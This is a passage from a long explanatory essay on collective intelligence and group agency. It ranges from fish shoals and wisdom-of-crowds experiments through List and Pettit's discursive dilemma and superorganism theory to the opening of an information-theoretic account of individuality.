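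The tetras did better than the shiners because each tetra can sense the gradient for itself. When Puckett and colleagues gave simulated fish this ability, groups generally improved, but large groups gained less than small ones, and fish that relied too heavily on their own senses drifted apart until the school broke up. So interaction gave shiners an ability they otherwise lacked, but it was not the best way of finding shade. It is also a little odd that the definition depends on what an isolated member could do. A shoal of shiners that finds shade has clearly solved a problem that a lone shiner could not, but it is much less clear that this is true of a shoal of tetras, even though they find shade at least as well.

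### Fish that tell attacks from false alarms

Both of those experiments took place in tanks, but in 2025 Korbinian Pacher and colleagues reported on a harder problem in a Mexican river, in *Better and faster collective decisions by larger fish shoals in the wild*. Sulphur mollies live near the surface of the El Azufre in Tabasco, in shoals of up to hundreds of thousands, and birds hunt them. When something disturbs a shoal, the fish dive together, which sends a visible wave across the water. They usually keep diving in waves, for up to several minutes, if the disturbance was an attack, but they stop after one dive if it was harmless. Researchers on the bank can therefore see whether the shoal has treated a disturbance as an attack.

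The team compared real attacks with harmless flights in more than 200 events. They focused on the great kiskadee, a bird that attacks in flight and touches the water only with its beak, so its attacks look much like harmless flights overhead. Larger shoals responded to more of the attacks, while their response to harmless flights stayed the same. After the first dive, they also took less time to decide collectively to continue. In the largest shoals, the fish correctly identified almost 100% of kiskadee attacks, according to *Better together*, published by Science of Intelligence, the research cluster behind the study.

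Having more eyes does not explain the steady rate of false alarms. Suppose that each of 100 fish has a 10% chance of noticing an attack and a 1% chance of mistaking a harmless bird for one, independently of the others. If all of them dive whenever any one fish is startled, the shoal almost never misses an attack, but it also dives at 63% of harmless birds. If they dive only when at least five are startled, the shoal responds to about 98% of attacks and about 0.3% of harmless birds. How the fish respond to one another can therefore matter more than how well each one detects attacks.

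Pacher's team doubts that mollies use a simple quorum like this, because each fish in so large a shoal is unlikely to watch all the others. They suspect that the shoal is in a state called criticality, in which information travels through a large system especially well, but this is still a conjecture. The gains also continued at tens of thousands of fish, although according to the encyclopedia the benefits of size should level off in large groups.

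The researchers did not assign fish to shoals of different sizes, so large shoals may have differed from small ones in other ways, such as where in the river they gathered. Pacher says in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Smarter together* that such detection would be impossible for a single fish. This is probably right, but the study compared only smaller and larger shoals.

### People who see one another's estimates

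Seeing one another's answers does not always help a crowd of people judge better, even if interaction makes animal groups intelligent. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked people factual questions over several rounds and let some of them see what others had answered. The answers became more alike, but the crowd's estimate did not get more accurate. According to Salminen's summary, the correct value also became less central in the range of answers, which made the range a misleading guide to the truth, and people became more confident although the crowd had not improved.

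Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. Their participants also revised their estimates after learning what others thought, but each person was connected to particular neighbours in a network. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's estimate became more accurate even as people's answers grew more alike. In centralised networks, where one person was connected to everyone else, the group's error was more likely to grow.

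A numerical example shows how both results are possible. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 98, 110 and 125.

| What happens | Guesses afterwards | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the other guesses | 98, 110, 125 | 111 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 104.5, 110.5, 118 | 111 |
| The same, except that the first person does not move | 98, 110.5, 118 | 108.8 |
| The others move halfway to the third person's guess | 111.5, 117.5, 125 | 118 |
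| The others move halfway to the first person's guess | 98, 104, 111.5 | 104.5 |

When everyone moves halfway to the mean, the mean stays where it was. The guesses are less diverse, but the crowd is no more accurate, and the true value, which used to lie between two of the guesses, is now below all three. Lorenz and colleagues found something close to this. The members' average squared error, however, falls from 243 to 151.5, while the crowd's squared error stays at 121. Whether the interaction helped therefore depends partly on whether one cares about the crowd's answer or its members' answers.

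The mean moves only if some people have more influence than others or revise less. Becker and colleagues found that the more accurate people tended to revise less, which pulls the crowd towards the truth, as in the third row. In a centralised network, who is at the centre matters more, because a badly informed person there pulls everyone away from the truth, while a well-informed one can make the crowd much more accurate. In the models in Katsikopoulos and King's *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups* (2010), an expert is almost always more accurate than the collective for a single choice between two options. However, it is hard to know who the expert is.

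The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two experiments differ, because nobody in Lorenz's groups had a special position either. Equal influence only prevents one person's mistake from dominating the group. The improvement depends on accurate people keeping their estimates, and that probably varies with the question. Someone who has looked up the population of Geneva can be confident in their answer, but when everybody is guessing, the person who happens to be closest has no particular reason to keep theirs. Lorenz and colleagues similarly suggested that the effects they found occur mainly within a certain range of difficulty and confidence.

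Connections can also improve with experience. Shirado (2022), in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, had 2,786 people in 120 groups play a repeated game in which they decided how to respond to an unpredictable danger. At first, the social networks spread false information and discouraged people from taking necessary action. When people could change whom they were connected to, the networks helped them make better decisions over time. It would be hard to predict whether a group will do better or worse knowing only that its members interact. The result seems to depend on who listens to whom, and whether they have reason to.

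### Traffic jams and panics

If interaction is enough to make a collective, a great many groups are collectives. On a busy motorway, each driver watches the road and brakes when the car in front brakes. If each brakes a little harder than the one before, a jam soon forms, and it can travel backwards along the road. No driver could produce this alone. The drivers gather information partly independently and affect one another, just as the fish do. A panicking crowd meets the same conditions, yet hardly anyone would call the crowd or the drivers in the jam collectively intelligent.

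The usual reply is that the outcome has to be adaptive for the group. The encyclopedia's definition already includes something like this, since a jam does not solve a problem. In *Collective intelligence as a public good*, Leonard and Levin (2022) turn the idea into a measure by defining a group's collective intelligence as the difference between what the group achieves and what its members would achieve on their own, allowing for the resources used, such as energy and attention. If one ant cannot move a beetle and twenty can, the difference is large. Drivers in a jam would each get home sooner on an empty road, so the difference is negative.

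This deals with intelligence, but less well with what makes a group a unit. A crowd can rush for the exits because of a fire or because a car backfires. The people might respond to one another in exactly the same way both times, so it would be strange if they were one thing during the fire and merely many people during the false alarm. In Tumer and Wolpert's terms, a transport department could define a world utility for the motorway, such as average speed, and the jam would then be a collective that performs badly.

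Biologists' work on alarms suggests that panic and good detection are closely related. In the model in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, individuals evolve a bias towards alarm when missing a threat is worse for them than a false alarm. This works well in small groups. In large groups, the bias amplifies quickly, so the group catches most real threats but also reacts to many false ones. Real fish seem to avoid this problem. They startle very easily, yet *The case against efficiency* reports that their false alarms rarely spread beyond a few fish, while true alarms can set off a whole school. Natural selection has presumably had a long time to adjust how readily fish copy one another, but not how readily drivers do.

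"Adaptive for the group" is also ambiguous. The neurons in a brain succeed or fail together, so we would expect evolution to favour whatever helps the whole brain. Leonard and Levin point out that in a fish school or a bird flock, selection acts mainly on individuals, whose interests can conflict with the group's. Such a group may do better than its members would alone and still fall well short of what full cooperation could achieve. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior describes simulations in which selfish individuals evolved the ability to sense gradients together, although there was no selection for good shoals as such. The shoal in the shade is therefore adaptive if the word means only that the members benefit, but it may not be if the word means that evolution shaped the behaviour because it benefited the group.

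Even a benefit to the members is hard to demonstrate. If fish in larger schools survive more attacks, that may be because the many targets confuse the predator, whether or not the fish respond to one another. *Collective escape waves provide a generic defence against different avian predators* explains that a proper test would vary the number of animals both with and without social responses between them. A laboratory experiment by Ioannou and colleagues came close by showing live predatory fish virtual prey on a screen. The predators mostly attacked lone prey, and they attacked prey moving in alignment with their neighbours less than prey in disordered groups. For the mollies, Science of Intelligence's *The shoal remembers* cites earlier research in which the diving waves made birds less successful and slower to attack again. That is reasonable evidence that the fish gain from diving together.

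Human crowds often have neither a designer nor a history of selection to settle what counts as success. A bank run is good for the depositors at the front of the queue and terrible for those at the back, and it is not obvious what it would mean for the run to be good for the crowd. That question would have a clearer answer if the crowd had goals of its own.

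## The view that a collective is an agent in its own right

Some philosophers think that an organisation literally has goals and beliefs, and they count it as an agent alongside the people who work there. A bank, for example, has clearer goals than a crowd of depositors trying to withdraw their money. Its managers might sell half its loans to raise cash, and if they resigned, their successors would probably carry on selling. The best-known defence of this view is Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011).

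List writes in *Group agency and social ontology* that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states, such as beliefs and aims, to groups as well as to people, but that group agency still has "individualistic" foundations. List and Pettit agree with the plural view that a group consists only of its members, organised in some way, with no separate group spirit, but they deny that the members are the only agents.

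### What a group agent has to do

On their account, an agent has goals and some representation of its surroundings, and it acts to make its surroundings match its goals. Their book gives the example of a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. The robot counts as an agent because it does this wherever the cylinders fall, whereas a single success might have been an accident. A group has to be robust in this way too, and it has to keep pursuing its goals when members leave or change their minds.

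Pettit contrasts group agents with the bond market, a generation, and bathers who save a swimmer. Each bond trader is trying to make money, and nobody buys or sells to achieve a goal of the market as a whole. Commentators still say that the bond market wants a smaller deficit, and a finance minister who ignores the market may regret it. A generation is even less like an agent. "The younger generation wants cheaper housing" means that many young people want it, and nobody is in a position to act for the generation.

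The bathers come closer to being an agent in their own right, because they share an aim and coordinate to achieve it. But they disperse once the swimmer is ashore, and they have no way of taking up a new aim together or settling what they believe about anything else.

*Redundant Group Agency* (Moen, 2019) sets out three standards that List and Pettit expect an agent to meet. Its beliefs should fit the facts, its beliefs and desires should fit one another, and its actions should fit its beliefs and desires. People do much of this without thinking, but in a group somebody has to organise it. Pettit (2023) therefore gives a larger role to the group's "voice". On his account, a group agent needs flexible purposes, members who acquiesce, a voice that they authorise, a way of constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. Constructing the voice is difficult because a group's views can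 be inconsistent even when each member's views are consistent.

### Three judges and one verdict

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, uses a version in which three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for an injury. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if the defendant negligently caused the harm and had a duty of care towards the victim. The judges vote as follows.

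| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did negligence cause the harm? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was there a duty of care? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, yet a majority accepts each premise and most of the judges reject the conclusion that follows from the two premises. This can happen because different majorities support the two premises, and only Judge C belongs to both.

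The defendant goes free if the court votes only on the verdict, but has to pay if the court votes on each premise and deduces the verdict from the results. Both procedures seem reasonable, and the judges' opinions are the same under both.

Pettit calls the general problem the "discursive dilemma", since it can affect any group that gives reasons for its decisions. The questions need not come up at the same time. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it considers spending more on everything else as well. If it wants a balanced budget, its earlier votes commit it to saying no. But a majority may still say yes, even if every member has a workable budget in mind. One member would pay for defence by cutting other programmes, another would cut defence to pay for the other programmes, and a third would raise taxes and spend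 more on both. Each of the party's three positions then has two votes out of three, although no workable budget can combine them.

### Why a better voting rule does not help

It is tempting to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule of a very natural kind will do. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, *p* and *q*, along with "*p* and *q*" and the negations of all three. A rule takes in everybody's judgements and gives back the group's. They ask the following of it:

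- It must work for every combination of judgements the members might hold, provided each member's own judgements are complete and consistent (universal domain).
- It must treat the members equally, so that swapping two people's sets of judgements never changes the result (anonymity).
- The group's view of a proposition must depend only on what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition (systematicity).
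- The group's judgements must themselves be complete and consistent, and must include whatever follows from them. Completeness means that the group accepts either each proposition or its negation.

No rule can meet all these conditions, as the case of the three judges shows. Let *p* be the claim about negligence and *q* the claim about duty. Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not both *p* and *q*". Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect each time. So the court has to accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations: "not *p*", "not *q*" and "both *p* and *q*". These are also contradictory.

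The same argument works for larger groups with an odd number of members. Adding two people at a time, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, gives each of the three propositions one more supporter. The problem arises more simply in an even-numbered group, because its members might split equally over *p*. Then *p* and "not *p*" have the same support, and the group must accept both or neither.

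A group therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It could give up anonymity and let one judge decide everything, but then, as Moen says, the group's attitudes would just be that judge's. It could give up completeness by requiring unanimity, but Pettit objects that the group would then have no answer to many pressing questions.

A group might also avoid the problem because of how its members' judgements happen to line up. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) showed that majority judgements are consistent if an odd number of members can stand in a single line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority's judgements are the same as that person's and are therefore consistent. The three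 judges cannot form such a line. Judge C would have to stand between A and B to meet this condition for the premises, but then the two who reject liability are on opposite sides of C, who accepts it.

Groups most often give up systematicity. A court does this when it votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them, because it treats the verdict differently from the premises. This keeps its judgements consistent by overruling the majority on the verdict. The court could overrule the majority on a premise instead, but it has to reject at least one of the majority's three judgements because they cannot all be true.

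### From consistency to a mind

Pettit argues that any group with a shared purpose will come under enormous pressure to stand by its earlier judgements, even when most of its members now disagree with what those judgements imply. The group needs judgements about its opportunities and the best means to its ends. As these accumulate, they will eventually settle what it ought to say about some new question. If it ignores them whenever the current majority feels differently, its actions will work against one another and outsiders will stop taking it seriously. The party that promised low taxes and high spending would be ridiculed. It can revoke an old promise occasionally, but not routinely.

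Members of such groups make sure that the group's judgements are consistent with one another, even when this means departing from their own views. Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason".

A group can even reach a conclusion that all of its members reject. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection works, and they can afford it. One worker doubts that the protection works, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't afford to lose the pay rise. Each condition therefore passes by two votes to one, although all three workers would vote against the sacrifice itself. If they decide by voting on the conditions, the company judges that it should make the sacrifice.

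This is the main reason for saying that the group has a mind of its own. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had argued that saying a group believes something is only an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members believe it. That works for a generation but not for the company, since no worker holds the belief in question. The company still behaves as an agent with that belief would, buying the equipment and drawing further conclusions from the decision. Pettit sees no reason to insist that the company only appears to be an agent. The material it is made of can't be a reason, since nothing about brain tissue looks inherently mental either.

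The claim is more modest than the phrase "group mind" suggests. Pettit denies that there is any collective consciousness. Groups of this kind have no senses or memory beyond their members', make yes-or-no judgements without degrees of belief, and mostly have opinions only on matters that concern their purpose.

A group agent need not be intelligent either. A court's judgements can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong. Suppose three judges each have a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and all these judgements are independent. The table shows how often the court would reach the right verdict.

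| The facts | Voting on the premises | Voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true (liable) | 61% | 49% |
| Only one premise is true (not liable) | 83% | 89% |
| Neither premise is true (not liable) | 95% | 98% |

When the defendant is liable, a judge must get both premises right to reach the correct verdict, which happens only 49% of the time. Condorcet's theorem then works in reverse, and a majority vote on the verdict is slightly less accurate than a single judge. Voting on the premises avoids this, but it also finds more defendants liable who are not. Which court is more intelligent depends on how many defendants are liable and which mistakes matter more. Neither factor has much to do with which court is more of an agent.

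Sometimes a group is intelligent because its conclusions differ from its members' beliefs. Moen describes a procedure in which different subgroups decide different premises. On a dam project, for example, the geologists might correctly judge that the rock is porous but wrongly think that the reservoir would hold water anyway. The engineers might know that a reservoir on porous rock will leak but wrongly think that this rock is solid. If each team decides the question it understands, the project correctly concludes that the reservoir will leak, although nobody working on it believes this. Moen takes unanimous rejection by competent members as a sign that a group has gone wrong. That is often sensible, but not here, because each team is competent on only half of the problem.

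### Acting together without a group agent

Many groups act together without meeting such a demanding standard. On Michael Bratman's account, acting together requires only that individuals have interlocking intentions. As Pettit reports it, two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it, each intends this because both do, and all of this is openly known to both. Two sailors who intend to bring a boat into harbour together would meet these conditions, as would the bathers, but people at a bus stop would not, since each intends only to catch the bus.

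Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves out an important part of acting together. If two people are walking together and one turns back without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert explains this by a "joint commitment", which the walkers make together and neither can cancel alone. People can also be jointly committed to believing something as a body. A committee may have to stand by its report in public even if some members privately think it is nonsense. In Bratman's account, by contrast, sharing an intention doesn't by itself create obligations, though people who share one have usually made promises or raised expectations that do.

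Gilbert calls jointly committed people a "plural subject", so the walkers are already a unit of a sort. Pettit thinks a group can satisfy Gilbert's account or Bratman's without being an agent. The members of a club might all understand, and even be committed to, the rule that the club believes whatever the latest majority believes, yet the club could easily contradict itself from one month to the next. The criticism is fair if the question is what makes an agent, but less fair to Bratman, who was trying to explain how people act together. Neither account covers a honeybee swarm, which settles on a nest site without any shared intentions.

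Stoutland (2008) makes roughly the opposite complaint about accounts built on interlocking intentions. The intentions in these accounts still belong to the members, no matter how they refer to one another, and Stoutland thinks that many groups themselves have intentions and beliefs.

List and Pettit need something like these weaker accounts to explain how a group agent forms. Townsend (2013) notes in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that if a group becomes an agent by undertaking to reason collectively, it seems to need to be an agent already in order to undertake anything. The natural reply to this puzzle is that the members take the first step. On List and Pettit's account, as Moen reports it, a group agent forms when each member intends to form and enact the system that will make the group's decisions. People can do that together before there is any group agent, much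 as the bathers can save a swimmer. This account fits the founding of a company better than it fits a state that grew up over centuries, whose citizens may never have intended to form such a system.

### Members who vote strategically

The procedures that keep a group consistent can also give its members a reason to lie. In the court that votes on premises, Judge A believes that negligence caused the harm but that there was no duty of care. If A votes honestly, the court finds the defendant liable, which A thinks is wrong. If A falsely denies that negligence caused the harm, that premise fails by two votes to one and the court finds the defendant not liable. The court's official view is then that negligence did not cause the harm, although two of its three judges believe that it did.

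Moen argues that this is a serious problem for group agents. List and Pettit follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in thinking that a thing is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to explain and predict what it does. We predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, because working through its circuits would be impractical. But this method works only if the thing mostly believes what the evidence supports. Moen imagines a political party with three members, who all know that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose policies to cut emissions, and they vote against the scientific claim in order to protect that position. The party denies something that every member believes, and Moen thinks we can explain this only by looking at the members.

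This example is weaker than the court example. Two of the three also reject the claim that warming would justify the policies, so the party would not support them even if everybody voted honestly. Moen says that lying might still be useful in case a colleague changes their mind.

List and Pettit anticipated the general problem. They showed that members do best by being honest if the group decides each proposition separately and extra support for a proposition can never count against it. But deciding connected propositions separately is what causes contradictions, and Moen notes that the rules that decide them separately without contradiction are degenerate ones, such as dictatorship. List and Pettit also suggest getting members to care more about the reasons than about the result, perhaps because others will think well of them for it. That might work for judges, who have to publish their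 reasoning and have a professional reputation to lose, but it seems less likely to work at a party conference. Moen concludes that group agency is an idealisation that real people often fail to live up to.

Lying members may not make a group as unpredictable as Moen suggests. A party that denies climate science because it dislikes climate policy looks a lot like a wishful thinker, and most observers would find the party easy to predict. Moen considers a person like this, Linda, who rejects the evidence because she wants to go on consuming as before. He says she is different because she doesn't contain smaller agents plotting against each other. That may be true, but Dennett's test depends only on whether we can predict Linda, so what she contains should be irrelevant.

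Moen's argument is stronger for close votes, where the group's position depends on what each member expects the others to do. In those cases, we would probably do better to study the members. Moen accepts that treating groups as agents sometimes works, so the disagreement is partly about how often it is necessary.

### Whether the dilemma shows a separate mind

Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, objects to inferring from the discursive dilemma alone that a group has a mind. The dilemma shows that a group's judgement can differ from those of its members. To conclude that the group has a mind, we also need a reason to think we must posit one.

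Such a reason might come from social science, if the best theory of parties or firms had to mention their beliefs. Roth doubts that any such theory is well enough established to overcome the strong intuition that only individuals have minds, especially as there are rival theories that refer only to individuals. The reason might instead be practical. People who want their party to succeed can see that it has to be consistent, whatever social scientists say. Roth reads much of Pettit's argument this way.

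The practical version has its own problem. Roth imagines three colleagues, on their way to a conference in Chicago, deciding whether to take the train from the airport. They vote on whether it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. The votes follow the same pattern as in the pay case, so the group decides to take a train that each of them would rather avoid. If they board it against their own judgement, each seems to be acting irrationally, which is a problem for an argument that depends on what a rational member would see. But each may also intend to follow whatever the group decides. Boarding is then rational, but the members' own intentions explain everything the group does, so there seems to be less need to attribute a mind to the group.

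Pettit can fall back on the explanatory version, which doesn't require the members to be rational. The practical version also has some support. A colleague who intends to do whatever the group decides won't know what to do until there is a decision, and nobody could work out that decision from the three colleagues' private views about the train without knowing that they voted on the conditions and derived the rest. So the members' intentions explain their behaviour only together with the group's judgement. It is debatable whether this makes the judgement a mental state or just a fact about a vote that three people have agreed to respect.

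The philosopher Robert Rupert raises the same worry about groups in general. If we know what each member thinks and what they say and write to one another, we can apparently explain everything the group does, so attributing mental states to the group explains nothing more. One could object that this argument would also rule out our own beliefs, since neurons presumably explain everything we do. Rupert replies that each of us has first-person evidence of having a mind, and that there is no such evidence for groups. This is a good reason to accept that we have minds, but less obviously a reason to deny that groups do, since we credit other people and dogs with beliefs mostly because of how they behave.

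Critics of group minds sometimes appeal to simplicity, arguing that we should not assume more minds than we need. Sprevak and Statham (2015) compare explanations in terms of individuals with explanations in terms of groups on three measures of simplicity, and argue that the individual explanations are not simpler on any of them. They conclude only that the case against group minds should not rest on simplicity, which leaves open whether group minds exist. Rupert, too, treats their existence as an empirical question.

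The two sorts of explanation often answer different questions. The party's earlier promises of low taxes and more defence spending may be enough to explain why it rejected the September spending plan. The same explanation would hold for many different sets of members and ways of voting. But to explain why one delegate wept during the debate, we would need to know about that delegate. Frank Jackson and Pettit defended a similar view in 1992, arguing that explanations at the two levels give complementary information.

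### Whether people are unified in the same way

Carol Rovane thinks List and Pettit's position is unstable because it combines the claim that groups can be agents with the claim that human beings have a special status as natural persons who come first. Pettit writes that it is up to the natural person whether to put the group's goals ahead of their own. Rovane thinks rational unity always takes effort and will, so nobody has it just by being born with one brain. On her view, people can achieve it within a whole human life, within part of one, or across several.

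A civil servant might spend the day arguing for a policy that she votes against at the weekend. List and Pettit would describe her as one person who has agreed to set her own opinions aside at work. Rovane would say that if the ministry is a group agent, the thoughts she has at her desk belong to the ministry's point of view, and her own point of view covers only the rest of her life. On this view, forming a group agent would typically make its members less unified. Roth's travellers, who board the train against their own judgement, would be a small example of this.

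People have to work at being consistent. Someone who wants both to save money and to buy a new car has to decide which matters more, perhaps through a kind of internal debate. But a dog or a small child seems to be a single agent without such effort, presumably because one body has to go one way or the other. A committee has no single body to unify it, and if its members stop trying to be consistent, it soon stops being an agent. So Rovane's view is more plausible for the unity that comes from reflecting on one's reasons than for the simpler unity that animals have. How much reflective unity a person has depends on how much of their life they have brought under one set of aims, and committees can also achieve this to different degrees.

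## The view that being a unit is a matter of degree

If people and committees can both be more or less unified in their aims, perhaps unity in general comes in degrees. Many biologists think so because of how bodies and colonies work. A dog is clearly one animal and a flock of starlings is many, but an ant colony is harder to classify. Its members move around separately, yet most never reproduce, and a worker that left usually could not start a new colony.

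### Superorganisms

In 1911 the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is a true organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities for getting food, producing similar systems, and protecting itself and usually its offspring (quoted in *Contextual organismality*, Díaz-Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues, 2016). An ant colony does all of this, though different ants do different parts. *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) also credits Wheeler with noticing that colonies last without merging, and that they develop rather than forming when solitary insects gather.

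Biologists call a colony this integrated a superorganism. The idea lost favour after the 1960s, when researchers came to prefer explanations based on genes and kinship. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober revived it in 1989 with a new criterion, under which a colony is a superorganism if selection between colonies is stronger than selection within them. Selection within a colony may favour a worker that lays its own eggs while its nestmates work, whereas selection between colonies may favour a colony whose workers forage well, because it can leave more daughter colonies.

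This criterion leaves out how a colony holds together from day to day, which also interested Wheeler. Most researchers now explain that by local interactions, much as they explain how bees choose a nest. In some *Pheidole* ants, for example, soldiers give off a chemical that stops larvae from becoming soldiers. If there are too many soldiers, fewer larvae become soldiers, and the balance returns within a few generations of workers. Canciani and colleagues argue that such explanations are incomplete for honeybees because the colony's organisation also regulates its members from above. But even the local feedback in *Pheidole* affects what kind of body a larva grows, whereas a shoal of shiners has no such effect on its fish.

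David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed the simpler approach of placing each group on two scales, one for how much its parts cooperate and one for how much they conflict. A group is more of an organism the more its parts cooperate and the less they conflict. The cells of a human body are near the extreme of high cooperation and low conflict. As *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* points out, the scheme doesn't depend on how the parts are inherited. The parts can even belong to different species, like aphids and the bacteria that live in them.

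A group can also move along these scales during its life. Díaz-Muñoz and colleagues describe how young honeybee queens fight to the death, with no cooperation, when a colony reproduces. Once one queen has won, the colony has very high cooperation and little conflict. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* changes even more. While food is plentiful, its cells live separately and hunt bacteria. When they starve, they become much more of a unit, crawling together into a slug that then grows into a stalk with a fruiting body on top. The cells in the stalk die, and those at the top disperse.

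The scales are easy to apply but imprecise, because there is no agreed way to weigh a little more conflict against a lot more cooperation. Gardner and Grafen set a stricter test in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009). Natural selection tends to make organisms look as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, roughly the number of descendants they leave. Gardner and Grafen worked out when the mathematics behind this idea also lets biologists treat a whole group as if it were maximising its own fitness.

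Strong selection between groups is not enough to give a group adaptations of its own. In an example from the biologist George Williams, a herd of fast deer may survive better than a herd of slow ones, but only because each deer is fast, so the herd itself has no design. On Gardner and Grafen's account, a group has its own adaptations only when there is no selection within it. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* summarizes their result as applying to groups of genetically identical members and, to a lesser extent, to groups that repress competition over reproduction. The paper then reopens the question by distinguishing two ways of understanding the link between selection and maximising, which have different implications for groups.

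A slime mould slug made of identical cells would pass this test, since it makes no genetic difference which of them die in the stalk. A slug made of several strains would not, because a strain that sent fewer of its cells into the stalk would gain while the others lost. Conflict between strains also harms the slug as a whole, as slugs with more of it move less well.

A honeybee colony is harder to classify. Workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to its own son but only 0.25 to a son of the queen, so it can gain by laying. Its relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375 if the two workers have the same father and 0.125 if they don't. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, the average is 0.15, which is below the 0.25 for the queen's sons, so each worker does better when the other workers' eggs fail and the queen's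 survive.

Workers do prevent one another from reproducing. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) describes this "worker policing" as a leading way for colonies to stay stable. Policing brings a honeybee colony close to passing the strict test, though Gardner and Grafen do not count it as an adaptation of the group. That is reasonable, because policing is useful only while there is still competition to suppress.

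The original theory also assumed that all members of a group belonged to one class. This is awkward for an account of the superorganism, because biologists mostly use that word for colonies with queens and workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) has since extended the theory to such colonies, where sterile or non-reproducing workers help the queen to breed and the species cannot live in any other way.

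### Is human society becoming an organism?

Some biologists think human societies are going through the kind of change that turned single cells into bodies and insects into colonies. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, argues for this using three measures that rose together in the earlier changes: size, specialisation, and "inseparability" (the inability of members to survive and reproduce apart from the group).

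Palaeolithic people lived in bands of about 25 to 40, several of which made up a tribe. Uruk, in Mesopotamia, had about 40,000 inhabitants at its peak, the first Persian empire had at least 17 million, and China passed a billion by 1982. Specialisation increased too. Palaeolithic societies had two to four distinct roles, the first city-states had more than ten, ancient Egypt had more than 60, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics currently lists 5,412. Carmel thinks inseparability was almost complete once there were cities, because no small group of potters and clerks had all the skills to start again on its own.

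The trend is real, but the method makes it look smoother than it was. Carmel records only the largest society at each date and leaves out declines, so the line for size can never fall. The count of occupations depends on how finely they are divided, and a modern statistical office has more reason to divide them finely than an Egyptian scribe had. There are no data on inseparability in the distant past, so Carmel infers it mostly from specialisation, which leaves at most two independent measures.

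Carmel lists three common objections. The first is that humans are flexible and self-aware and value their freedom, whereas cells and ants have little capacity to learn. The second is that humans are selfish and competitive. The third is that people in large societies have divided loyalties, which weakens the pressure on them to cooperate with any one group. Against these objections, people cooperate with strangers to a degree that other primates don't, recognising members of their own group by dress or accent. The objection about flexibility seems the weakest, because it shows only that people would make unusual parts.

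Reproduction is a bigger obstacle. Bourke reports that the biologist Jacobus Boomsma thinks new organisms arise only from "closed" groups, which no new genes enter after the founding pair. Human societies are open, since people marry outsiders and emigrate, so on Boomsma's view they never become organisms. Bourke thinks that Boomsma underrates conflict and that parts of the framework need more work. But human societies also fail Gardner and Grafen's test, because citizens have their own children and some have more than others. Police restrain theft and violence, but they don't restrain breeding the way worker bees restrain one another's.

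A modern city is much more of a unit than a Palaeolithic band in how much its members depend on one another, but hardly more of one in how they reproduce. Carmel offers the transition only as a hypothesis and thinks culture and technology are driving it. If they are, tests designed for genetic evolution may be the wrong tests.

### Carrying information into the future

One way round this problem is to measure unity without relying on genes, offspring or membranes. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) imagine visitors to another planet who have to pick out the individuals there without knowing what kind of life to expect. They propose that an individual is whatever carries information from its past into its future, and that it can do this to varying degrees.

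The proposal uses two quantities from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy measures how uncertain something is. If *S* can take several values, and *p* stands for the probability of each, its entropy is

*H*(*S*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

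Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*S*;*R*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R*|*S*)

Here *H*(*R*|*S*) is the average uncertainty about *R* that remains once one knows *S*. If someone tosses a fair coin and shouts the result across a noisy room, and the listener mishears one time in ten, the mutual information between the toss and what the listener hears is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

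Now divide the world into a system and its environment. Let *S* and *E* be their present states, and *S*′ the system's next state. Krakauer and colleagues define

*A\** = *I*(*S*′;*S*)

*A* = *I*(*S*′;*S*|*E*)

*nC* = *I*(*S*′;*E*|*S*)

*A\** measures how well the system's present predicts its future. *A* measures how much the system's present adds to that prediction for someone who already knows the environment, and *nC* measures how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. The total information that the system and environment together carry about the system's future equals *A\** + *nC*, or equivalently *A* + *I*(*S*′;*E*).

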